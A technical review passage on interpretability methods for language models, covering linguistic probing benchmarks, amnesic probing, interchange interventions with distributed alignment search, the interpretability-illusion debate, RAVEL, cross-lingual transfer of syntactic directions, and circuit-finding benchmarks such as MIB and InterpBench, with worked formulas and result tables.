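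**Instruction tuning.** In eleven comparisons between a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, the training raised the winning rate by an average of 10 points for morphology, 5 for syntax and 4 for reasoning, and lowered it by 3 for semantics and 1 for discourse. The individual results vary too much to support Waldis and colleagues' general conclusion that the models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. The change in morphology ranged from −8 points for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to +41 for FLAN-UL2, which also had the best overall score in the benchmark.

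Running Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six days on a graphics processor to compute the vectors and two more days for the probes. FlashHolmes leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence and trains on 1/32 of the examples, which reduces the computation to about 3 percent of the full benchmark's. A model's FlashHolmes rank should be within about 1.5 places of its full-benchmark rank, with 95 percent confidence. This is accurate enough to estimate roughly where a new model ranks, but not to distinguish models with similar ranks.

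Oota and colleagues used FlashHolmes on newer decoders from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compressed the models by storing weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. Compression reduced the scores for discourse, syntax and morphology, but with most compression methods, the models' vectors still predicted the brain activity of nine people listening to stories about as well as before. Predicting brain activity may therefore not depend on the information that a probe can no longer read.

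### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

A probe can find information in a vector even if later layers ignore it, so the probe's success does not show that the model uses that information in its own predictions. Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies, of which 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information. This success rate hardly differed between phenomena, even though models' accuracy on sentences varies from one phenomenon to another.

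Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the property and measuring what the model could no longer do. They train a linear probe and then take out the part of every vector that lies along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

In the two-number example above, "authors" changes from (2, −1) to (1.2, 0.6) and "author" from (0.5, 1) to (0.8, 0.4). The probe now gives both words the same score, −1, so it no longer separates plural from singular. A new probe might still detect the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the training and removal until linear probes fail. They then have the model predict words from the altered vectors. Because any removal does some damage, they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

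"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) tests whether BERT uses a linguistic property by removing that property from the model's representations and measuring how its word predictions change. The accuracy of a probe for a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it, so a property could be easy to read from the representations yet matter little to the predictions. This is the strongest reason not to treat a probing score as a measure of what a model relies on.

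*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel et al., 2022) tests BERT on choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", which requires number, rather than on predicting words in general, which may not. Removing number from BERT's vectors made it worse at choosing the verb form, so BERT did use a linear encoding of number. It encoded number separately for nouns and verbs, so a probe trained on nouns alone would have missed part of the encoding. Lasri and colleagues also identified the layers in which the information passed from the noun to the verb.

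Removing a property can leave it in a form that linear probes don't detect, and can also remove other information that lies along the same directions. Switching the property instead of deleting it, for example from singular to plural, gives a more specific prediction to test, namely that "is" should change to "are".

### Probes and behaviour in the same models

Researchers can also check whether probing scores matter by comparing them with the same models' performance on practical tasks. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that training on natural language inference gave the best sentence vectors for practical tasks, but training on translation gave better results on most of their probes. Scores on word content, one of the least abstract probing tasks, correlated positively with performance on every practical task.

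Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, made the most direct comparison, with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their probes reads the grammatical tree of a sentence from the distances between word vectors. It learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words match $d_{ij}$, the number of steps between them in the tree:

$$d_{ij}\approx\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

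The probe outputs the tree that best fits these distances, and the score is the share of links that are correct. A tree with four of a sentence's six links correct scores 0.67. Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether models with higher tree scores also scored higher on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

This syntax probe's scores did not clearly predict how models performed on BLiMP. Across the full benchmark, they accounted for about 5 percent of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. Two other syntax probes predicted no better. Even for subject-verb agreement, which should depend on grammatical structure, the relationship was close to zero.

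Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual links between words, such as the one between subject and verb. They compared whether the probe found the link with whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results agreed only 40 to 60 percent of the time, roughly as often as two coin tosses match.

Pronoun agreement was the one exception, with a significant correlation for two of the three probes. A control probe makes this less convincing. Its task, recovering similarities in word meaning, had nothing to do with syntax, yet its scores correlated strongly with the models' accuracy on irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, an occasional correlation is weak evidence of how models process grammar.

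The study shows that a good tree score is no substitute for testing a model's behaviour, but it does not rule out that models use syntax. The BLiMP scores of the 32 models may be too similar for a modest relationship to appear, as Agarwal and colleagues note for one of the probes. A model also does not need a complete tree to handle agreement, and a probe for the subject's number might have predicted the scores better.

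He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, found a gap in the other direction. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using probes to judge from the last token's vector whether a sentence was correct. On syntax, the probes scored 97 percent, while the models scored 56.1 percent when asked which of two sentences was better. Comparing sentence probabilities gave results in between. He and colleagues infer that the models encode more grammar than their answers reflect, and that even probabilities may understate it.

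The comparison favours the probe because it learns from labelled examples of the contrast being tested, while the other two methods get no such examples. BLiMP's templates can also reveal which sentence is wrong. In pairs such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", a probe could do well by learning that sentences with "ever" are wrong.

He and colleagues try to correct for such shortcuts by training a second probe on random vectors, one for each sentence. If $P$ is the original score and $R$ the score on random vectors, the corrected score is

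$$P\times\left(1+\frac{0.5-R}{0.5}\right)$$

A score of 0.90 would fall to 0.72 if the random vectors gave 0.60. But a random vector contains no information about the words in a new sentence, so the second probe should stay near 0.5 even when a single word is enough to determine the answer. The correction would then barely change the score. An average of ordinary word vectors, as in Conneau and colleagues' baselines, would be a better control.

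Waldis and colleagues found that model rankings from probing and prompting on BLiMP were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Most of the prompted scores were below chance, which suggests that the models had trouble with the instructions rather than with grammar. Model rankings on broader tests of knowledge and reasoning agreed moderately well with those from Holmes, and most closely with those from its reasoning datasets.

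The two studies seem to disagree about instruction tuning. He et al. found no significant change in probing scores, although the chat versions answered prompts about grammar better. In Holmes, scores for morphology and syntax improved on average. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of models and the scoring. Holmes's largest gains were in bigger models, and its winning rate can change a lot when many models score nearly the same.

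### Cues in the text

Researchers now also use probes to detect much more than grammar, which creates new opportunities for shortcuts. In their 2026 challenge to re-examine published results, the organizers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, list as a problem that linear probes might exploit information leaked by the wording of the text. They cite a 2025 paper by Boxo and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*. If a text mentions the property, a probe may only be detecting that mention. It could then fail when nothing in the text reveals what the model is doing, which is when a probe would be most useful.

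Once researchers have identified a cue that a probe could exploit, they can control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed.

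The paper therefore shuffles the success labels among states from the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. These controls can use position but nothing else that distinguishes a success from a failure. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position alone can't explain that margin, but the wording of the reasoning or the difficulty of the problem still might.

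## Changing one linguistic feature inside the model

To test whether a model uses the information that "author" is singular, researchers can make it treat the word as plural and check whether its predicted next word changes from "is" to "are". They do this with a swap intervention, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching.

### Swapping one direction

1. Run the model on a source sentence, "The authors near the senators", and save the vector of one token after one layer.
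2. Run it on a base sentence, "The author near the senators", up to the same point.
3. Copy part of the source vector into the base vector.
4. Let the model finish, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from an ordinary run on the base sentence.

Copying the whole vector would carry over everything else it contains, so researchers usually copy only one direction. Let $b$ be the base vector, $s$ the source vector and $a$ a direction of length 1. The new vector is

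$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

In an example with two numbers per vector, let the direction be $a$ = (0.6, 0.8), the base $b$ = (1, 3) and the source $s$ = (2, −4). The base has a value of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 along $a$, and the source has 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. The swap adds −5 times $a$, or (−3, −4), to the base, which gives (−2, −1). The new vector has the source's value of −2 along $a$, and its component at right angles to $a$ is unchanged from the base. If the model now gives "are" the higher probability, changing the value along this direction was enough to change the verb.

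### CausalGym

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to compare methods of finding such directions. SyntaxGym's test sets were too small for this, and half of their sentences were ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues kept the two grammatical versions of each item and cut them into matching regions, such as subject, preposition and second noun. They used the regions as template slots and recombined the words to generate many new pairs. Of CausalGym's 29 tasks, 28 come from SyntaxGym and one, on pronoun gender, is new.

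| Type | Tasks | Example (alternatives, then next word) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards behind the managers → is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any / some |
| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed, the comedian / While the students dressed the comedian → was / for |
| Clause structure | 4 | While the lawyers lost the plans / The lawyers lost the plans → they / full stop |
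| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / what the uncle grabbed → him / full stop |

Each task has 200 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing, and each pair is used in both directions, which gives 400 training and 100 test examples. The models are Pythia decoders with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest model gives the right next word a higher probability than the wrong one 62 percent of the time, and the largest does so 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

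The score for one swap is the log odds-ratio. Let $y_b$ be the word that fits the base and $y_s$ the word that fits the source, with $p$ for probabilities before the swap and $p^*$ for those after it:

$$\text{log odds-ratio}=\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right)$$

Suppose "is" and "are" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap and 0.2 and 0.6 after it. The ratio is (0.8/0.1) × (0.6/0.2) = 24, so the score, its natural logarithm, is about 3.2. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. The score can be positive even if the preferred word stays the same. If the probabilities after the swap were 0.7 and 0.2, the score would be 0.83, although "is" would still be 3.5 times as likely as "are".

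Arora and colleagues make the swap in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. They do this after every layer, at the last token of every region. Information about grammatical number must be somewhere in the stream after each layer to reach the output, so they take the highest average score among the regions at each layer, then average these scores over the layers.

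### Seven ways to choose a direction

- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** starts with a random direction, makes swaps on the training pairs and adjusts the direction to make the source's word more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
- **A linear probe** supplies its weights as the direction.
- **Difference in means** subtracts the average plural vector from the average singular one.
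- **Linear discriminant analysis** starts from the same difference and corrects it for how the vectors vary within each group.
- **Principal component analysis** takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using labels.
- **Clustering** (k-means) splits the unlabelled vectors into two groups and subtracts one group's centre from the other's.
- **A random direction** provides the baseline.

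Only DAS uses the model's output to choose its direction. The next table gives results averaged over all 29 tasks. As with probes, selectivity is the score minus the result on a control task.

| | Pythia-1b, score | Pythia-1b, selectivity | Pythia-6.9b, score | Pythia-6.9b, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
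| Clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal components | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Before the subtraction, DAS is far ahead. On Pythia-1b, its score corresponds to multiplying the odds of the source's word by about 46,000, compared with 39 for the probe. But DAS trains on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, so Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. They replaced the two possible next words with "dog" and "give", so in the gender task, for example, the swap has to turn "dog" into "give" instead of "he" into "she". Nothing in English grammar connects a man's name with "dog", so a high score on this task must come from the method's flexibility.

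DAS also did well on the control tasks. Subtracting those results put it behind the probe in every model with at least 160 million parameters, but it stayed slightly ahead in the three smaller models.

The subtraction is not equally fair to all methods. A probe learns only to separate the two groups of sentences, which are the same in the control task, so its direction should hardly change. Its control score mostly reflects how the swap happens to affect "dog" and "give", which are not neutral words because "give" is a plural verb form. On Pythia-14m, swapping the whole vector in the agreement task with "behind the managers" scores 3.28, but its selectivity is 4.82, which is possible only if some of its control scores are negative. The probe's selectivity on Pythia-1b is inflated in the same way, but the reversal would hold without this, since the probe's score before the subtraction (3.66)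 is higher than DAS's score after it (3.34).

Low selectivity also doesn't prove that DAS found the wrong direction for the real task. DAS may find the model's own representation of number when there is one, and some other usable direction when the labels are arbitrary. The control shows that a high DAS score alone can't distinguish these cases.

The problem is clearer in individual tasks than in the averages. In the same agreement task on Pythia-14m, DAS scores 3.47 and the probe 3.15, both close to the score for the whole-vector swap. Another task tests whether "ever" or "never" follows "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has". The model gets only 38 percent of these right, and swapping the whole vector scores just 0.10, yet changing only the direction found by DAS scores 5.50. This suggests that DAS produced a state that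 neither sentence would normally cause, so the whole-vector swap is a useful check on any direction that DAS finds.

### Success in a random network

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a variant of DAS had substantial effects even in a network with random weights. Arora and colleagues likewise found effects in Pythia-1b before it was trained.

DAS can usually find a suitable direction even in an untrained network, which has learned nothing about grammar. It needs only a direction along which the base and source vectors differ and a change alters the output in the intended way. An untrained network turns "author" and "authors" into different vectors, its output responds to almost any change in them, and DAS has a thousand or more dimensions to search.

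Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can meet the two conditions through two unrelated parts. The *disconnected* part differs between the sentences but has no effect on the output. The *dormant* part could affect the output but normally has the same value in both sentences. Swapping values along the sum of the two parts changes the dormant part because the disconnected part differs.

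Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The input normally reaches the output only through the third unit. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the direction has equal parts of the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source, although the third unit hasn't changed.

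Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the feature they tested is which name comes first. Earlier work had traced how the model's attention mechanism handles this and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, the part of that layer that processes each token's vector separately. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected.

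They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. In the table, 0 percent means the swap left the model's preference for the right name unchanged, and more than 100 percent means the swap reversed that preference on average.

| What the swap replaces | Preference lost | Predictions that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
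| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole state does not help. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Every direction there can affect some later component, so for this comparison Makelov and colleagues treated the part that three important attention heads cannot read as disconnected. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found such a direction in it, and its effect was even stronger. They call these directions an interpretability illusion, and recommend searching in the residual stream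 and checking a direction's role by other means as well.

### The reply

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how a network spreads information over many units. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but removing the disconnected part of its direction and swapping along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

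This counterexample works only if the remainder is not rescaled. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter than that. Once it is rescaled, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale, but they expect this to make the failure worse, when in this example it removes the failure. However, the supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling, and both directions fail without it, so the test can't distinguish them in this network, which was meant to illustrate the difference.

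Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 percent of the predictions, which they take to mean that DAS found nothing there. The other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that is removed, can be large even when the effect is small. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only insert one particular answer.

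The two sides agree on most of the results but disagree about whether a direction that works only under intervention belongs in an explanation of the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS changed about 70 percent of the predictions when applied to the residual stream and 4 percent when applied to the MLP. The random-weights result is hard to reconcile with the reply, since such an MLP can't have learned anything about the order of names. Searching only in the residual stream is sensible but not sufficient, because CausalGym does so and DAS still does well there on arbitrary labels.

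According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, experiments like this show that changing a part of the model changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that this part is *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for other kinds of input.

### Two mechanisms during training

Arora and colleagues also used the swaps to trace how information moves through Pythia-1b and when the model learned to move it. One task uses the negative polarity item "any". After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the next word can be "any", but after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" it should be "some".

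In the finished model, the information that the subject is negative moves along the sentence in stages. It reaches "that" in the early layers, "has" in the middle layers, and "landed" in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any". At training step 1,000, swaps had an effect only at the first word and at "landed". By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and by step 3,000, "that" had become important too.

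The other task uses a filler-gap dependency, the link between a word such as "who" and the empty position later in the sentence where its meaning belongs. "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs a word like "him" at the end, but if "who" replaces "that", the sentence is already complete. By training step 2,000, the mechanism involved "that" or "who", the following "the" and the last word. After step 10,000, it also involved the verb "forged".

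In both tasks the model first learned to carry the information straight to the end of the sentence, and later began passing it through intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues conclude that it learned the mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. But the checkpoints they describe are at least a thousand steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would also look sudden. The order of the stages is better supported, because DAS and the probe largely agree on which positions matter in each layer.

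### RAVEL

A direction that turns "is" into "are" might also change much else, and CausalGym would not detect this. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for such side effects using facts about entities. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least 500 entities and four to six attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

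Suppose a method claims to have found where the model represents the continent of a city. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and copy that part of the internal state from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The benchmark combines two scores:

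- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute in which the answer changes to the source entity's value.
- **Iso** (for isolation) is the share of prompts about other attributes in which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two. A method with a Cause of 0.8 and an Iso of 0.6 would get 0.7.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama 2 7B, using either entities or prompts that had not occurred in training. All scores are percentages.

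| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, trained on both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing scores about 50. It never changes the chosen attribute, so its Cause is about 0. It also never disturbs the other attributes, so its Iso is about 1, since the model answers these prompts correctly. Five of the eight methods in the table score below 50 on at least one of the two tests, so they do no better there than leaving the model alone. The best score is only about 16 points above this baseline. The separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative than their average. Copying more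 dimensions generally raises Cause and lowers Iso.

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Adding Iso to its training objective raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts, with features that took up about 4 percent of the vector's dimensions. The attributes were also easier to separate in later layers. For a city's country, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

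Every supervised method failed to separate certain pairs of attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues suggest these failures may show how the model organizes its knowledge. This seems plausible for country and language. If a model derives a city's language from its country, moving Paris to Japan should change the language too, and a method that kept "French" would misrepresent the model. A low Iso can therefore reflect a bad method or a real dependence between two facts. When several methods fail on the same pair, this favours the second explanation but doesn't establish it, because the methods might all share a weakness.

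Huang and colleagues advise repeating the comparison on any new model, since their results come from only one, released in 2023.

### Other constructions and other languages

A direction that depends on a quirk of one set of templates should fail on sentences built differently. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used this prediction in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) to test whether Pythia models handle related constructions in the same way. For example, "I know who the man liked" and "It was the boy that the man liked" are different constructions, but both put the object of "liked" before the verb. The researchers trained DAS on some of seven such constructions and tested it on others.

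The directions transferred to constructions left out of training. In single-clause sentences, their effect on these constructions was significantly larger than on either of two controls at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same next words as the real task but no missing object, so transfer could not come just from making a full stop more likely. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things, and it did not seem to extend between sentences with different numbers of clauses. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions, such as questions, to rarer ones.

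Testing whether a direction found by DAS transfers to new constructions addresses some of the doubts that control tasks raise about the method. An arbitrary direction can work on the sentences it was trained on, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a construction that was not in the training data.

The same approach works across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies in 15 languages, though not every language has all three. They used mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. For example, a direction learned from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" might be tested on whether the model chooses "è" or "sono" after the same subjects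 in Italian. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than on controls with unrelated answer words or a different construction.

It was also stronger between languages with similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every position examined. Belonging to the same language family explained less. The amount of training text in a language seemed to matter little, although those correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

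The templates are close translations of one another, so a direction might connect equivalent words instead of representing grammar. The researchers reply that the directions also worked with new answer words, which is good evidence against this objection. They also argue that translation alone would not produce stronger transfer between similar languages. This is less convincing because, by their own measurements, similar languages also share more vocabulary and tokens. However, shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since transfer also exceeded the controls between languages with different scripts.

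A direction that works in many languages is still only part of the mechanism. For example, English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for two. A number direction found in English might work less well in Arabic, but the lower score would not show how the model represents the dual.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the sets of components, rather than single directions, that models use for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. It finds that these sets, too, are partly shared between languages, and that more is shared when both languages visibly mark the agreement. This suggests that sharing depends more on what two languages require at the verb than on which languages they are.

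## Benchmarks for circuits and learned features

Swapping one direction can show where a model holds a piece of information, such as a noun's number, but not which components put it there or how it reaches the output. A circuit describes that route as a set of components and connections. Researchers have several automatic methods for finding circuits, but most papers report tests on only one or two tasks, with metrics specific to that paper. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) evaluated all the methods on the same tasks and data, with the same metrics.

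MIB has one track that scores methods for finding circuits and another that scores methods for finding the part of an internal vector that represents a given concept. CausalGym and RAVEL also score the second kind of method, but on narrower sets of concepts.

### MIB's tasks and data

| Task | Example | Test items (public / private) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" → Mary | 1,000 / 1,000 |
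| Arithmetic | The sum of 13 and 25 → 38 | 1,000 / 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| Multiple choice | A box is brown. What colour is it? (four options) → D | 50 / 50 |
| ARC, school science questions | How does a tiger get stripes? (four options) → D | 1,188 / 1,188 easy, 586 / 586 hard |
| RAVEL (concept track only) | Paris is on the continent of → Europe | 1,000 |

MIB uses four models, none of them current: GPT-2 Small from 2019, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B from 2024. GPT-2 Small answers only 6 percent of the colour questions correctly, so a circuit for that task would not be very informative, and MIB leaves out such pairings of model and task.

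Each item comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the values for interventions. For "Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to", one counterfactual replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", and another replaces it with "John", which makes "Nick" the right answer. Mueller and colleagues fix these inputs because the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for the right name over the random one.

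The private test set discourages researchers from tuning their methods to the test data. For IOI, it contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data, and researchers have to upload their circuits to get a score.

Few of MIB's tasks test a linguistic property. IOI comes closest, but a model can solve it by choosing the name that occurs only once. The others require arithmetic, factual knowledge or matching an answer to a letter. MIB therefore can't show which method best finds the circuit for subject-verb agreement or negative polarity, and the ranking may be different there. Grammar would also be a practical choice, because minimal pairs such as "author" and "authors" are ready-made counterfactuals and there is already good evidence that models represent number. When a method fails to find a less well-established concept, it's hard to tell whether the method is bad or the model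 doesn't represent the concept.

### Two scores for a circuit

To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on the original input but gives everything outside the circuit the values it would have on the counterfactual. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With $C$ for the circuit, $N$ for the full network and $\varnothing$ for an empty circuit, faithfulness is

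$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the preference for the right answer over the other is 4 in the full model and −4 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a preference of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

Faithfulness depends on how many connections the circuit keeps, so MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections. Two areas summarize the resulting curve, where $k$ is the share of connections kept:

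$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help the model give the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The following invented curves show the difference:

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
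|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Each area is a sum of strips, and the area of each strip is its width times the average height of its two edges. For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.11. For CMD, the distances from 1 are 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the strips add up to 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.29. Method A has the better CPR because its circuits leave out components that work against the right answer, while method B has the better CMD because its circuits behave more like the full model, which includes those components.

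If a curve never rises above 1, the two areas add up to 1, as they do for method B. The scores therefore give different information only when a circuit exceeds the full model, which happens often. On IOI with Gemma-2, the best CPR is 3.20, so on average the circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. The published CPR and CMD scores also come from different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues keep the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

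Both areas give most of the weight to large circuits, although people can realistically read only small ones. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the area, and those with less than a tenth account for only a tenth. A method could recover nothing below that size and still have a CMD of at most 0.1 if its larger circuits were perfect.

### Checking against a known circuit

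Faithfulness can't show whether a method found the circuit the model really uses, because nobody knows that circuit for an ordinary model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Of these, 85 started from programs that a tool called Tracr compiles directly into transformer weights. Tracr's own networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones with three objectives:

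1. The network has to give the right output.
2. Swapping a component that belongs to the circuit has to change the output as the same swap does in the intended program.
3. Swapping any other component has to leave the output unchanged.

Earlier training of this kind lacked the third objective, so the chosen components could behave correctly under swaps while other components performed part of the computation. Training with all three objectives continued until the main models passed every swap test on held-out data.

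The remaining model performs a simplified version of IOI. One attention head detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. Mueller and colleagues trained their own version with six layers of four heads each. Since they know which connections belong to its circuit, they can report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it (guessing gives 0.5).

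Most of the compared methods estimate the effect of replacing a single connection's signal. Exact patching makes every replacement separately, which is slow. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the signal by the gradient of $m$, so a signal that rises from 1 to 3 with a gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 1. Other versions use integrated gradients, with steps either between the two inputs or between the internal states they produce.

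| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen, CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, replacing signals with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
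| Integrated gradients, steps between internal states | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes (similarity of signals, no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients with steps between inputs works best overall, but results on the known circuit give this little support. On that circuit, the method does worse than attribution patching with average signals and only ties with information flow routes, which does little better than random on two of the three CMD columns. Methods that use counterfactual signals have an advantage on CMD because the test makes the same kind of replacement. The known-circuit results suggest that part of their lead on CMD comes from this resemblance, as with LIME in removal tests.

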